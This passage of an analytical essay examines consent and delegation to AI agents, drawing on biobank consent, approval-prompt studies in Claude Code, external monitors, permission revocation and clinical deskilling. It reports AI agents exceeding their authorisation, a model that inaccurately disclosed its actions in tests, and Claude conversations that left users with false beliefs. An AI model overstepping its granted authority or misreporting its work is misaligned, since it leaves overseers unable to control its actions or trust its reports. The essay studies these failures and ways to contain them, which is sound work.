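CHRIS has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011, partly because Italian law required specific consent and renewed consent for new studies. Participants agree to research in several broad areas, such as heart disease and neurology, and make separate choices about matters like data sharing and what happens to their samples after death. They can change these choices online or by phone. The study recruited 13,393 adults, exceeding its target of at least 10,000.

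Between 2011 and 2018, 22 participants changed a choice, or about 1 in 600. According to Mascalzoni and colleagues, half of the changes came within about 18 days, but one came after more than five years. Nearly everyone (99.7%) agreed that the study could contact them again. Asked about death or incapacity, about 86% were willing to leave their samples and data available for research, 9% wanted them anonymised and 5% wanted them destroyed. The options were therefore useful to some people, even though hardly anyone changed their choices later.

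CTRL reached far fewer people. Its researchers invited patients who had already joined the main study, and 91 of 600 registered. Of the 86 whose visits the team could track, 67 logged in only once. Nobody returned to change a choice between March 2020 and July 2022. One person looked at the news page and nobody opened the contact page. The first step included an introductory video of nearly three minutes, but on average people spent less time than that on the whole step.

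The response to notices was just as limited. Fifty-eight people had asked to hear whenever researchers shared their data. The team later notified 50 of them, and none logged back in. Haas and colleagues take this as a sign that the notices didn't cause consent fatigue, since nobody tried to stop the notices. The lack of logins could equally mean that people had stopped paying attention, or that a short email was all they wanted. The records don't show which explanation is right, and too few people answered the questionnaires to show whether CTRL improved trust, satisfaction or knowledge.

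The difference between the two projects probably has a lot to do with their design. CHRIS participants must make their first choices at a study centre, with an assistant's help, before they can join. CTRL was optional, and most people joined, if at all, after an email. CHRIS is also a local project whose staff speak the regional dialect. The favourable report on CHRIS comes from the people who run it, and they acknowledge that they haven't done a formal evaluation.

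A larger Australian project offers some evidence about who uses such choices. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports that about 80% of participants in a genetic carrier screening programme agreed to share their data. For health and medical research, 82% of all participants agreed, but only 32% of those who had asked questions about data use, themselves or through their partner, did so. The researchers conclude that the people who asked were likely to restrict sharing anyway. That may be right, but some of the others might also have become more cautious if they had thought about the same questions.

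Recent reviews have not settled the matter. *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (2025) finds mostly qualitative research and calls for longer studies of whether people want to change their consent and whether they do. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* reports mixed effects on engagement and treats as an open question whether dynamic consent can work in large cross-border systems. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025), a case study of UK Biobank, one of the largest collections of health data, returns to the original difficulty that new technology keeps creating uses participants could not have anticipated when they joined.

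People who don't log in may be content, and a rarely used option can still matter a great deal to the few who need it. But a biobank can't rely on donors to notice when something goes wrong. If it began to misuse samples, the 22 people who changed their settings in CHRIS would be very few to watch for it on behalf of the other 13,371.

### Consent to AI training

Developers who train AI systems on personal data face a problem similar to the biobank's. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people can consent to the first use of their data but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a system may later produce from it. They call this a consent gap and divide it into three problems.

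The scope problem is that nobody can foresee what a system will generate. A voice actor might provide recordings for a model that produces audiobooks, and that model could later imitate her voice in political endorsements or hate speech. A system can also infer things that people never disclosed. The American retailer Target used shopping habits to identify pregnant customers, and a teenager's father reportedly learned of her pregnancy after advertisements for baby products arrived. Many people never get a chance to consent, because developers collect their data from public websites without telling them.

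The temporality problem is that a model has no natural end date. Developers keep training and adapting it, and its output may become training data for other models. Each further use is less connected to the original permission, a process Pistilli and Trevelin call consent decay. Removing one person's data from a model already trained on it is also very difficult, so withdrawing consent may have little effect.

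They call the third problem the autonomy trap. By consenting now, a person may help create a system that later limits her choices. For example, someone who shares her financial history may contribute to a lending system that classifies her as a bad risk and makes it harder for her to borrow.

Of the three, the scope problem seems the easiest to reduce. If the actor permitted only audiobooks, a political advertisement in her voice is outside her consent, even if nobody could foresee each sentence the model might generate. Manson's point about types of action applies here too. But there is no way to enforce the limit after other companies have obtained the model. A biobank can refuse to send out more samples, but a developer who has released a model publicly can't control what people do with it.

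The autonomy trap should be defined more narrowly, because people often make valid choices that restrict them later. Someone who takes out a mortgage has less freedom to leave her job, but she knows roughly what she is giving up. A person who shares data usually can't tell which future decisions it will affect. The trap is therefore mainly that people don't know what they are giving up. This is also the problem most relevant to a delegation path, where an early permission can change the options available at later steps.

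### From blood samples to decisions

The hospital group could ask its staff for broad consent before step 1. It might state the aim as staffing every ward safely and fairly, and allow the agents to draft and issue rosters but not to hire anyone, change pay or set budgets. A committee that includes nurses could review the results every three months. This consent would cover step 2, but step 3 would require new consent. The nurse would know much more about her position than if the group had asked only about drafts.

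The group could also give staff an online account with information about the agents and a way to object. Experience with CHRIS and CTRL suggests that few would use it after the first week, and frequent approval prompts for AI agents would demand even more of their attention. The group should therefore not treat a lack of objections as renewed consent. Individual choice also has a practical limit, because a ward needs a single roster for all its nurses, whereas a biobank can stop using one donor's blood and carry on with everyone else's.

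A more important difference is that the stakes can grow. The hundredth study of a blood sample gives the biobank no more authority over the donor than the first. More data may make a leak more harmful, but most of the risk is still to her privacy or her values. At the hospital, each new step gives the agents control over something else. Even within rosters, agents that decide who works at night can affect a nurse's health and income. A framework therefore has to name more than a subject, such as rostering. It also has to limit what the agents may decide and how much damage they could do before a person intervenes.

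The framework also has to protect the role of the people who enforce it. *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* describes how CHRIS has an internal committee for everyday decisions and three external bodies: an ethics board, a scientific board, and an evaluation committee that includes participants and assesses major changes. A new study leaves this oversight in place, but on a delegation path the agents may gradually take it over. If the hospital's committee started to rely on an agent to decide whether each new task falls within the staff's consent, the aims and limits would be the same on paper, but the staff would have lost the independent judgement that made it reasonable to accept them.

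The hospital group should therefore treat replacing an overseer with an agent as a fundamental change that requires re-consent. The same applies if the committee still meets but can no longer check the agents' figures independently. Someone outside the group would have to decide when that has happened, since a committee that depends on the agents may be the last to notice.

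## How people authorise AI agents today

Programmers who use AI agents already make the hospital group's choice every working day. They either approve each action or give the agent standing permission to act within limits. Both authorise the agent to act for the user, but neither gets consent from other people it affects, such as a colleague whose files it deletes.

### One task under two kinds of permission

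*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that has to rebook an employee's business trip because a supplier has moved a meeting. If the employee approves actions one at a time, the agent asks her before it holds a new fare, buys the ticket or emails the supplier, and she can refuse any of these steps. But the agent might pass the hotel booking to a sub-agent, a second agent that follows its instructions. If the sub-agent also has to ask her, she gets prompts about a plan she hasn't seen. Otherwise, she makes no further decisions about the hotel after approving the handover.

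With a standing permission, the employer sets the rules before anyone travels. In Armesto and Kolb's version, the agent may hold a fare and draft a message without asking if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare is at most 200 more than the old one. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It needs a person's approval to buy the ticket or change an international trip, so the employee might see only one prompt, for the purchase.

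Sub-agents cause a different problem because they get their tasks from the main agent, and a task looks the same to them whether or not the user wanted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company handles this in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A separate AI model checks each task before the main agent hands it over, while it is still possible to tell that the user didn't ask for it. When the sub-agent finishes, the model reviews everything it did and adds a warning if something looks wrong. Login credentials can't replace these checks. Yuthent (2026) explains in a draft document on internet standards that credentials show that some agent may act, but not that a particular action falls within what the person signed.

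*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) presents a framework in which a robot can pass a permission on only if the person has explicitly allowed it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) would let agents delegate but limit each sub-agent to its own part of the task. For example, a sub-agent assigned to look up a hotel's cancellation terms could not cancel the room.

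### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An institution approves the rules once, as a company does when it lets managers spend up to a fixed sum. The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks when an action is near the boundary, such as a fare increase close to the limit. If an action falls outside the envelope, the agent refers it to a person or does not take it.

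An action *a* has to pass four tests to fall inside the envelope *D*:

*D* = {*a* : meaning(*a*) and evidence(*a*) and method(*a*) and authority(*a*)}

The agent must have understood the request, used sources the rules accept, followed a permitted procedure and had the authority to act. An agent that relies on last year's travel policy fails the requirement on sources, even if it finds a good flight.

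An agent can often only estimate whether an action is allowed, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence when more is at stake. For example, if an agent must be 80% sure to hold a fare and 99% sure to buy one, an agent that is 90% sure may hold the fare but not buy it. This works only if the estimates are reliable, and they are likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Like broad consent in a biobank, an envelope permits types of action without describing each one. Armesto and Kolb also add rules for sequences of actions, so an envelope can deal with the interactions that make step-by-step approval misleading. A company may let a clerk draft and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. The hospital could similarly forbid its agents to set a ward's budget on the basis of their own hiring, though such rules only cover combinations that somebody has already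 recognised as dangerous.

The range of actions an agent may take can grow without anyone loosening a rule. If the hospital's agents may do whatever keeps the wards staffed, access to the payroll system gives them new ways to do it. The staff therefore need to know when the agents get new tools, as well as when the rules change.

Armesto and Kolb have not yet tested their framework, and both are executives at a company that develops related systems. They also stress that a bad policy can authorise harmful actions.

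### Measuring scope creep

In one of Haklidir's examples, a patient accepts a robot nurse's help with daily care. The nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, which in turn asks a bedside robot to administer it. Each handover looks reasonable, but the patient never said anything about medicine. Haklidir measures this kind of drift with a simple ratio:

scope creep = 1 − (current actions that were in the original grant ÷ all current actions)

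Suppose the hospital's agents now perform 16 kinds of action, and the original grant covered 8 of them. Scope creep is then 1 − 8/16, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the grant had covered all 16 and 1 if it had covered none.

The result depends on how people count actions, since hiring could be one action or five. The value also falls when agents take on more permitted work. If the hospital's agents start doing another 16 things that the grant covered, scope creep drops to 1 − 24/32, or 0.25, although they still do the same eight things that nobody permitted. The ratio also weights all actions equally, so changing the font on a roster counts as much as dismissing a nurse.

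Some changes don't affect the scope creep value. If managers stop reading the draft rosters, it stays at 0 because the agents still only draft, even though the nurse has lost the check she relied on. It is also 0 when two permitted actions add up to a forbidden one, or when an agent correctly carries out a valid instruction but defeats the person's intention. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* includes this last failure among five ways delegated authority goes wrong.

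Conversely, a high value doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong. If the staff later agreed to the eight new actions, the value would still be 0.5, because the ratio only uses the original grant. The ratio is also hard to calculate when the grant is vague. If someone tells a household robot to keep the house tidy, people first have to agree on whether that includes throwing away old food, and that may be what they disagree about.

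Haklidir covers some of these gaps with a separate index. It combines how irreversible an action is, how much time has passed since the person consented, how many handovers there have been and how vague the consent was. In the worked example, giving the patient medicine by mouth scores 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask her again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot may go ahead. Irreversible actions require new consent whatever their score. The weights and the threshold are illustrative, and Haklidir leaves finding values that suit a real hospital to later research.

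### How carefully people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company's earlier article reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

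The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to protect, so people may be more careful at work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Some of that fall could have arisen because hasty testers got through more prompts. Still, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain all the approvals. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have recognised the danger.

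Many users eventually get rid of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that users do this more often as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by their 750th session.

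### Earned trust or habit

Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the rise may come from users changing a default setting they never liked. Blockchain News reports that the time the agent worked by itself increased smoothly even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were responding to their own experience rather than to sudden improvements in the agent. But habits also form gradually, so we can't tell from a smooth rise which explanation is right.

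A better sign of trust is that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. If so, they have stopped approving actions in advance and now supervise the agent instead. But part of the difference may come from the settings, because a user who approves every action can stop the agent by saying no, while one who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt it.

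The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users approve prompts out of trust or habit. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and both approve 97%. One could have rejected all 10 dangerous prompts and 20 harmless ones, while the other rejected 30 harmless prompts and approved all 10 dangerous ones.

To tell whether users approve an agent's requests out of earned trust or habit, researchers would need to know how often each user rejects dangerous prompts and how often she rejects safe ones. If approval reflects earned trust, it should rise mainly for tasks the agent has done well, and fall after the agent makes a mistake or moves to riskier work. Users should also catch most of the dangerous prompts that researchers plant. If approval is a habit, it should rise for every kind of task, and users should spend less time on each prompt and miss more planted dangers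 as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's experiment comes closest to this test and suggests habit, at least within a session. A similar experiment with experienced users working on their own projects would be more convincing.

A website visitor clicks "accept" on a cookie banner because she wants to read the page, and the company then has a record of the click but little evidence that she decided anything. Approving an agent's command without reading it is similar. It might still count as consent if the warning was clear and the user chose to ignore it, like Dougherty's pedestrian who walks across a well-marked waste site. That defence weakens once the company knows from its own data that hardly anyone reads the fiftieth warning. The contrast with plans suggests that people give more thought to fewer, larger decisions, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing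 the work.

### An AI model as the approver

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. Users receive a notice and can switch back, but those who do nothing give standing permission without actively choosing to.

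In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had let through. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

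The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real cases, collected from Anthropic staff's own sessions, in which an agent had done more than the user had authorised. It missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier also sometimes treated one approval as permission for later, similar actions. People make the same mistakes about consent, and Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

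At the hospital, replacing a human check with an AI in this way would require new consent. Users have good reason to agree if the classifier is better, but they should still get to decide. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review actions when making high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When agents exceed their limits

A permission with limits offers little protection if the agent ignores them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company says the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely,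 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That doesn't establish that the model stays within its authority, because an agent can format a spreadsheet exactly as asked and still email it to someone who shouldn't have it.

Zhang and Zhang propose to enforce the most important limits outside the agent. When the user grants a permission, she sets a ceiling *B*, the full set of effects that the agent may ever cause under it. At any moment the agent has a smaller active permission *P*. A monitor that the agent can't alter compares each request with *P*. The design then guarantees that

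actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the business traveller's agent can pay only with a card that declines anything above the limit, it can't overspend even if it tries.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the monitor and no action does more than its request shows. It also does not ensure that an action within the ceiling is a good idea. For example, an agent with permission to email suppliers can still send one of them an embarrassing message.

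A good record can enlarge *P*, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling, *B*. Zhang and Zhang insist on this rule because an agent often produces the evidence that people use to judge it. The hospital group has no such ceiling, so good figures from the agents can lead managers to extend the permission itself.

### Does consent cover the next model?

Suppose the supplier has replaced the version of the model that the hospital used when the nurse agreed to the rosters. Whether she needs to consent again depends on whether she agreed to have the work done under certain rules or relied on the qualities of that particular model. If she agreed to the rules, the new model may be like the new researcher in Manson's example, whose arrival requires no new consent. If she relied on the model's qualities, she may be more like a patient who agreed to an operation because she trusted a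 particular surgeon, and who may well object if someone else performs it.

Zhang and Zhang say the original grant should list the kinds of change it can survive, which they call a transition envelope. If a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the permission, even if the agent hasn't tried to do anything new. They don't want users to face a new dialog after every update, and they recognise that other changes can matter as much as a new model. The examples in this table are invented, and the responses follow Zhang and Zhang's classification.

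| What changes | Example at the hospital | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or memory | The supplier installs a new version | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this type of change |
| Its tools | It gains access to payroll | Work out what it can now do, then restrict it or ask for a new grant |
| Its sub-agents | It passes night shifts to another agent | Limit the sub-agent to that task |
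| The stage of the work | It moves from drafting rosters to issuing them | Require a separate permission for the new stage |
| The information it relies on | It turns a ward's email into a lasting rule | Trace the source and review it before high-impact actions |
| The safeguards | Managers lose the power to block a roster | Stop until someone with higher authority approves |

Comparing software files doesn't settle whether an agent is the one the user authorised. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that someone could restore an identical copy of an agent after its permission had been revoked, while an agent whose software had been rebuilt might still be the intended successor. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether an authorisation still holds. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026),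 a small change of settings can affect an authorisation while a large change elsewhere doesn't.

All three proposals concern the limits of an agent's authority. Zhang and Zhang's is a formal model, and they haven't measured how often changes make real permissions outdated or how often users would have to renew them. A long list of permitted changes would mean the nurse was giving almost blanket consent, while a short one would bring back the constant prompts that people don't read.

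People who approve an agent because of its record have evidence only about the version that produced that record. A newer version may be more capable but less suitable. GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Rai cites. If users had carried their old permissions over to it, they would have been relying on its predecessor's record. The smooth rise in how long Claude works by itself suggests that many users do carry their trust over to new releases, though it doesn't show whether they think about it.

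The hospital group could tell staff at step 1 that it will test every new version on past months' rosters before using it, and will ask them again if it changes supplier. But a version that leaves fewer shifts understaffed might also be more likely to act without permission, so the tests should include tasks in which the agent ought to stop and ask a manager.

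## Whether consent can still be withdrawn later

People who defend open-ended consent usually add that it can be withdrawn. Hansson and colleagues made free withdrawal a condition of broad consent in biobanks, and a patient who lets her doctor decide until further notice relies on the same protection. If the nurse at the hospital can refuse any later step, it seems to matter less that nobody could describe those steps to her at the start.

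Withdrawing consent ends a permission from then on. It doesn't make earlier acts wrong, and it can take time to carry out. A woman who has lent her car may ask for it back while the driver is on the motorway, but he still has to drive it home. To take back decisions from its AI agents, the hospital group has to be able to stop them and have someone else who can do the work. The people who decide also have to be able to tell whether taking the decisions back would be better.

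### Stopping agents that have handed out work

Suppose the hospital's rostering agent has asked a second agent to find a temporary nurse for Saturday night, and the second agent has reserved one through a staffing agency's booking system. The hospital then cancels the task, revokes the agent's login credentials and sees the program close. On Saturday the agency's system still turns the reservation into a booking, and the hospital receives and is billed for a nurse it didn't want.

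In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why none of these measures is enough. A system that acknowledges a cancellation has only accepted the request or tried to act on it. In MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to other systems, a task may be cancelled while its underlying work is still running. Revoking a credential blocks that credential, but the agent may already have used it to create another one or to start a job that no longer checks it. A closed program may have left work in other companies' queues.

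The hospital should not shut down every agent that took part, because some may also be doing work that is still permitted. The second agent, for example, may also find temporary staff for the outpatient clinic under a separate permission that nobody has withdrawn. Shutting it down would leave the clinic without those staff, but if it keeps running, it may complete the Saturday booking. The hospital therefore needs a record of which permission each piece of work depends on.

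In Zhu and Wang's procedure, each permission has a version number. When someone withdraws the permission, a central ledger retires that version, so nobody can issue new authority under it. Every outside system that can carry out an action then installs a "fence", which blocks any action relying on the retired version at the point where it would take effect. A few actions may get through before the fence is up, and the outside system has to account for each of them. Work that also has a second valid permission can continue once the system formally transfers it to that permission. Finally, the systems compare the messages they have sent and received, because a request can still be in transit between two systems when both correctly report that they have no work left.

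The procedure ends with one of three answers: the old permission can have no further effect, it still can, or nobody can tell. A system that fails to reply never counts as stopped. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action went through in all three runs without a fence, including one where the permission had been retired centrally. Fences blocked it in two ordinary runs, after a restart, and when an outdated process tried again. The tests involved no real outside providers, so they support the design but don't show how it would work with a staffing agency.

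The guarantee covers only the systems the hospital has registered. If the agency's software can't install a fence or report what it has accepted, nobody can tell whether the permission has ended. The procedure also can't undo a booking that took effect before the fence was installed. The hospital's ability to withdraw permission therefore depends partly on which outside systems it lets its agents use.

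### Whether anyone can still do the work

Once the agents stop, ward managers have to write next week's rosters themselves, and they may do it badly if they haven't built one for three years. Researchers have measured this kind of problem in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

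Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after it. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. The researchers suspect that doctors who come to rely on the software pay less attention without it.

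The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the patients probably differed in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors' overall detection rate without AI, 25.7%, was also well below the American target of 35%.

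*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this loss of skill only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then found no clear loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

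| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a modest loss remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were also about 17 months apart on average, and the extra practice could have hidden a loss.

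The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If they are right, a hospital that took decisions back from AI could expect a few bad months and then a recovery. But the doctors in both studies still examined every patient themselves, whereas a ward manager who has built no rosters since step 2 has had much less practice.

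Some lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how people use Claude, gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. That loss is acceptable as long as GPS works. Similarly, the hospital doesn't need every manager to be able to build a roster, but it needs enough who can to cover the wards if it has to stop using the agents.

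### What it costs to leave

The exit cost is what it would take to withdraw a delegation and do the work another way. In the earlier example, each of the hospital's steps brought a gain of 2 units, and *k* steps together caused a loss of 0.5*k*². Suppose the exit cost after *k* steps is 0.2*k*² units, because the group has to replace more skills and records the further it has gone. If the group leaves, it gives up the gains and escapes the joint loss, but incurs the exit cost. The last column shows the result if the group has maintained a fallback that limits the exit cost to 1 unit.

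| Steps taken | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Value of leaving with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.2 | −1 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −5 | −1 |

At step 5, the exit cost is 0.2 × 25, or 5 units. The group is now worse off than if it had never started, and everyone in it may know this, but it loses less by staying than by leaving. If the path continued on the same terms, leaving would become the better option only at step 7, when staying would be worth −10.5 and leaving −9.8.

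With the fallback, the group would leave at step 5, because −1 is better than −2.5. For the fallback, managers might build one roster a month by hand, and the group might keep its staff records in a format that other software can read. This takes time and money, but it is worth up to 1.5 units to a group that ends up at step 5. If the group thinks it has a one in three chance of getting there, and would otherwise stop at an earlier step, the fallback is worth up to 0.5 units in advance. But at steps 1 to 4 the group would choose to stay even with the fallback, so anyone looking for savings will see the monthly practice rosters as waste. The group is therefore likely to abandon the fallback before it needs it.

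Consent isn't invalid just because it is hard to withdraw later. Patients validly consent to heart surgery even though they can't change their minds halfway through, but they know this beforehand. The nurse at step 1 didn't know how hard it would be to leave at step 5.

The group stays at step 2, where it is 2 units better off, but the exit cost also keeps it from leaving at step 5, where it is 2.5 units worse off. An outsider who sees only that the group stays can't tell these situations apart, so "they could have left" is a poor argument that staff approve.

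### Choices that change the person who judges them

Even if the group can stop the agents and bear the losses from leaving, somebody has to judge whether leaving would be better, and the course the group has taken may have changed that person. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) raised a general form of this problem in her book *Transformative Experience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and changes her core preferences or goals.

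Paul illustrates the first part with durian, a fruit. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who hears that it smells like dead rats, or that people either love or despise it, still doesn't know how she would value the taste. Trying a fruit rarely changes who a person is, but getting a cochlear implant might. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Transformative ethics* gives the example of a person deaf since birth who regards deafness as an important part of their identity. After getting an implant, that person could come to regret having been born deaf.

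People normally choose by comparing how much they value the possible outcomes. The deaf person can't do this, because they don't know how they would value hearing. They also have to decide whether to rely on their current values or the ones they would have afterwards. As Preposterous Universe puts it in the introduction to an interview with Paul, asking people who already have implants doesn't show whether the choice is good from the standpoint of someone who hasn't made it.

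Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, extend the problem to experiments. Researchers compare people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't. If the treatment transforms people, the two groups may stop being comparable in a way that the data don't show. The hospital could have this problem if it compared job satisfaction on wards with and without agents, because the two groups of staff might have come to want different things from their jobs.

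Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) argue in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* that informed consent deals poorly with transformative choices because of what it assumes about autonomy, rationality and information. More disclosure is of limited use to a patient who can't yet know how she would value the outcome. She also depends on clinicians with more power and expertise than she has.

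A single roster won't transform anyone, but according to *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019), many transformative experiences build up gradually over long periods. A ward manager might once have judged a roster partly by whether a recently widowed nurse got her weekends off. After five years, she may judge it by the percentage of shifts filled, because the agents report that figure. Like Ullmann-Margalit's drifter, she never decided to change. At step 5, the agents change her standard more directly by proposing the targets.

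Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they would become. This may be a good reason for a nurse to retrain or emigrate, but it is a much weaker reason for a hospital to experiment with its patients' care.

### Can later approval validate an earlier consent?

Suppose that staff at step 5 say they are glad it all happened. The law sometimes gives later approval retroactive effect, which lawyers call ratification. If an employee orders beds without authority and the hospital, knowing the facts, later approves the order, the law generally treats the employee as having had authority from the start. The staff's later approval is also better informed than their original consent, because they now know what the arrangement is like. If we respect consent because people are usually the best judges of their own lives, it seems odd to prefer the opinion they held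 when they knew least.

But consent also gives people control over what others do to them, which it can only do if they give it beforehand. If a man takes his neighbour's camera without asking and she later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, but she had no chance to refuse. Ratification mainly determines who is bound by a deal, so it doesn't show that the employee was right to order the beds.

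Approval is also harder to rely on if the arrangement itself produces it. Suppose a pill made everyone who took it glad to have taken it. Their gladness would not justify slipping the pill into someone's coffee, and it would not even be evidence that the pill was good for them. The staff's approval at step 5 is less suspect, but five years with the agents have shaped it.

Later approval therefore can't validate the earlier consent, though staff can use it to give up complaints about the past. It is also weak evidence for the system if staff would have approved of whatever happened. If nurses at a similar hospital without agents are just as happy with their arrangement, neither group's approval is strong evidence for either system. Nurses who have recently worked under both would be better judges. The hospital could also compare the results with a standard it wrote down before step 1. Regret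 can also be misleading, since a manager may regret a choice that served her well by the values she had when she made it.

### How users rated conversations that might disempower them

Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence on how well approval tracks people's interests. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. The most common severe type, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

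A few conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. About 0.048% contained evidence that a user had adopted a false belief, sometimes an elaborate conspiracy theory, and 0.018% contained evidence that a user had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, but soon regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

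Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. But it was still above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. Users seem to have marked a conversation down when they noticed the harm, and people with a false belief usually don't notice that it's false.

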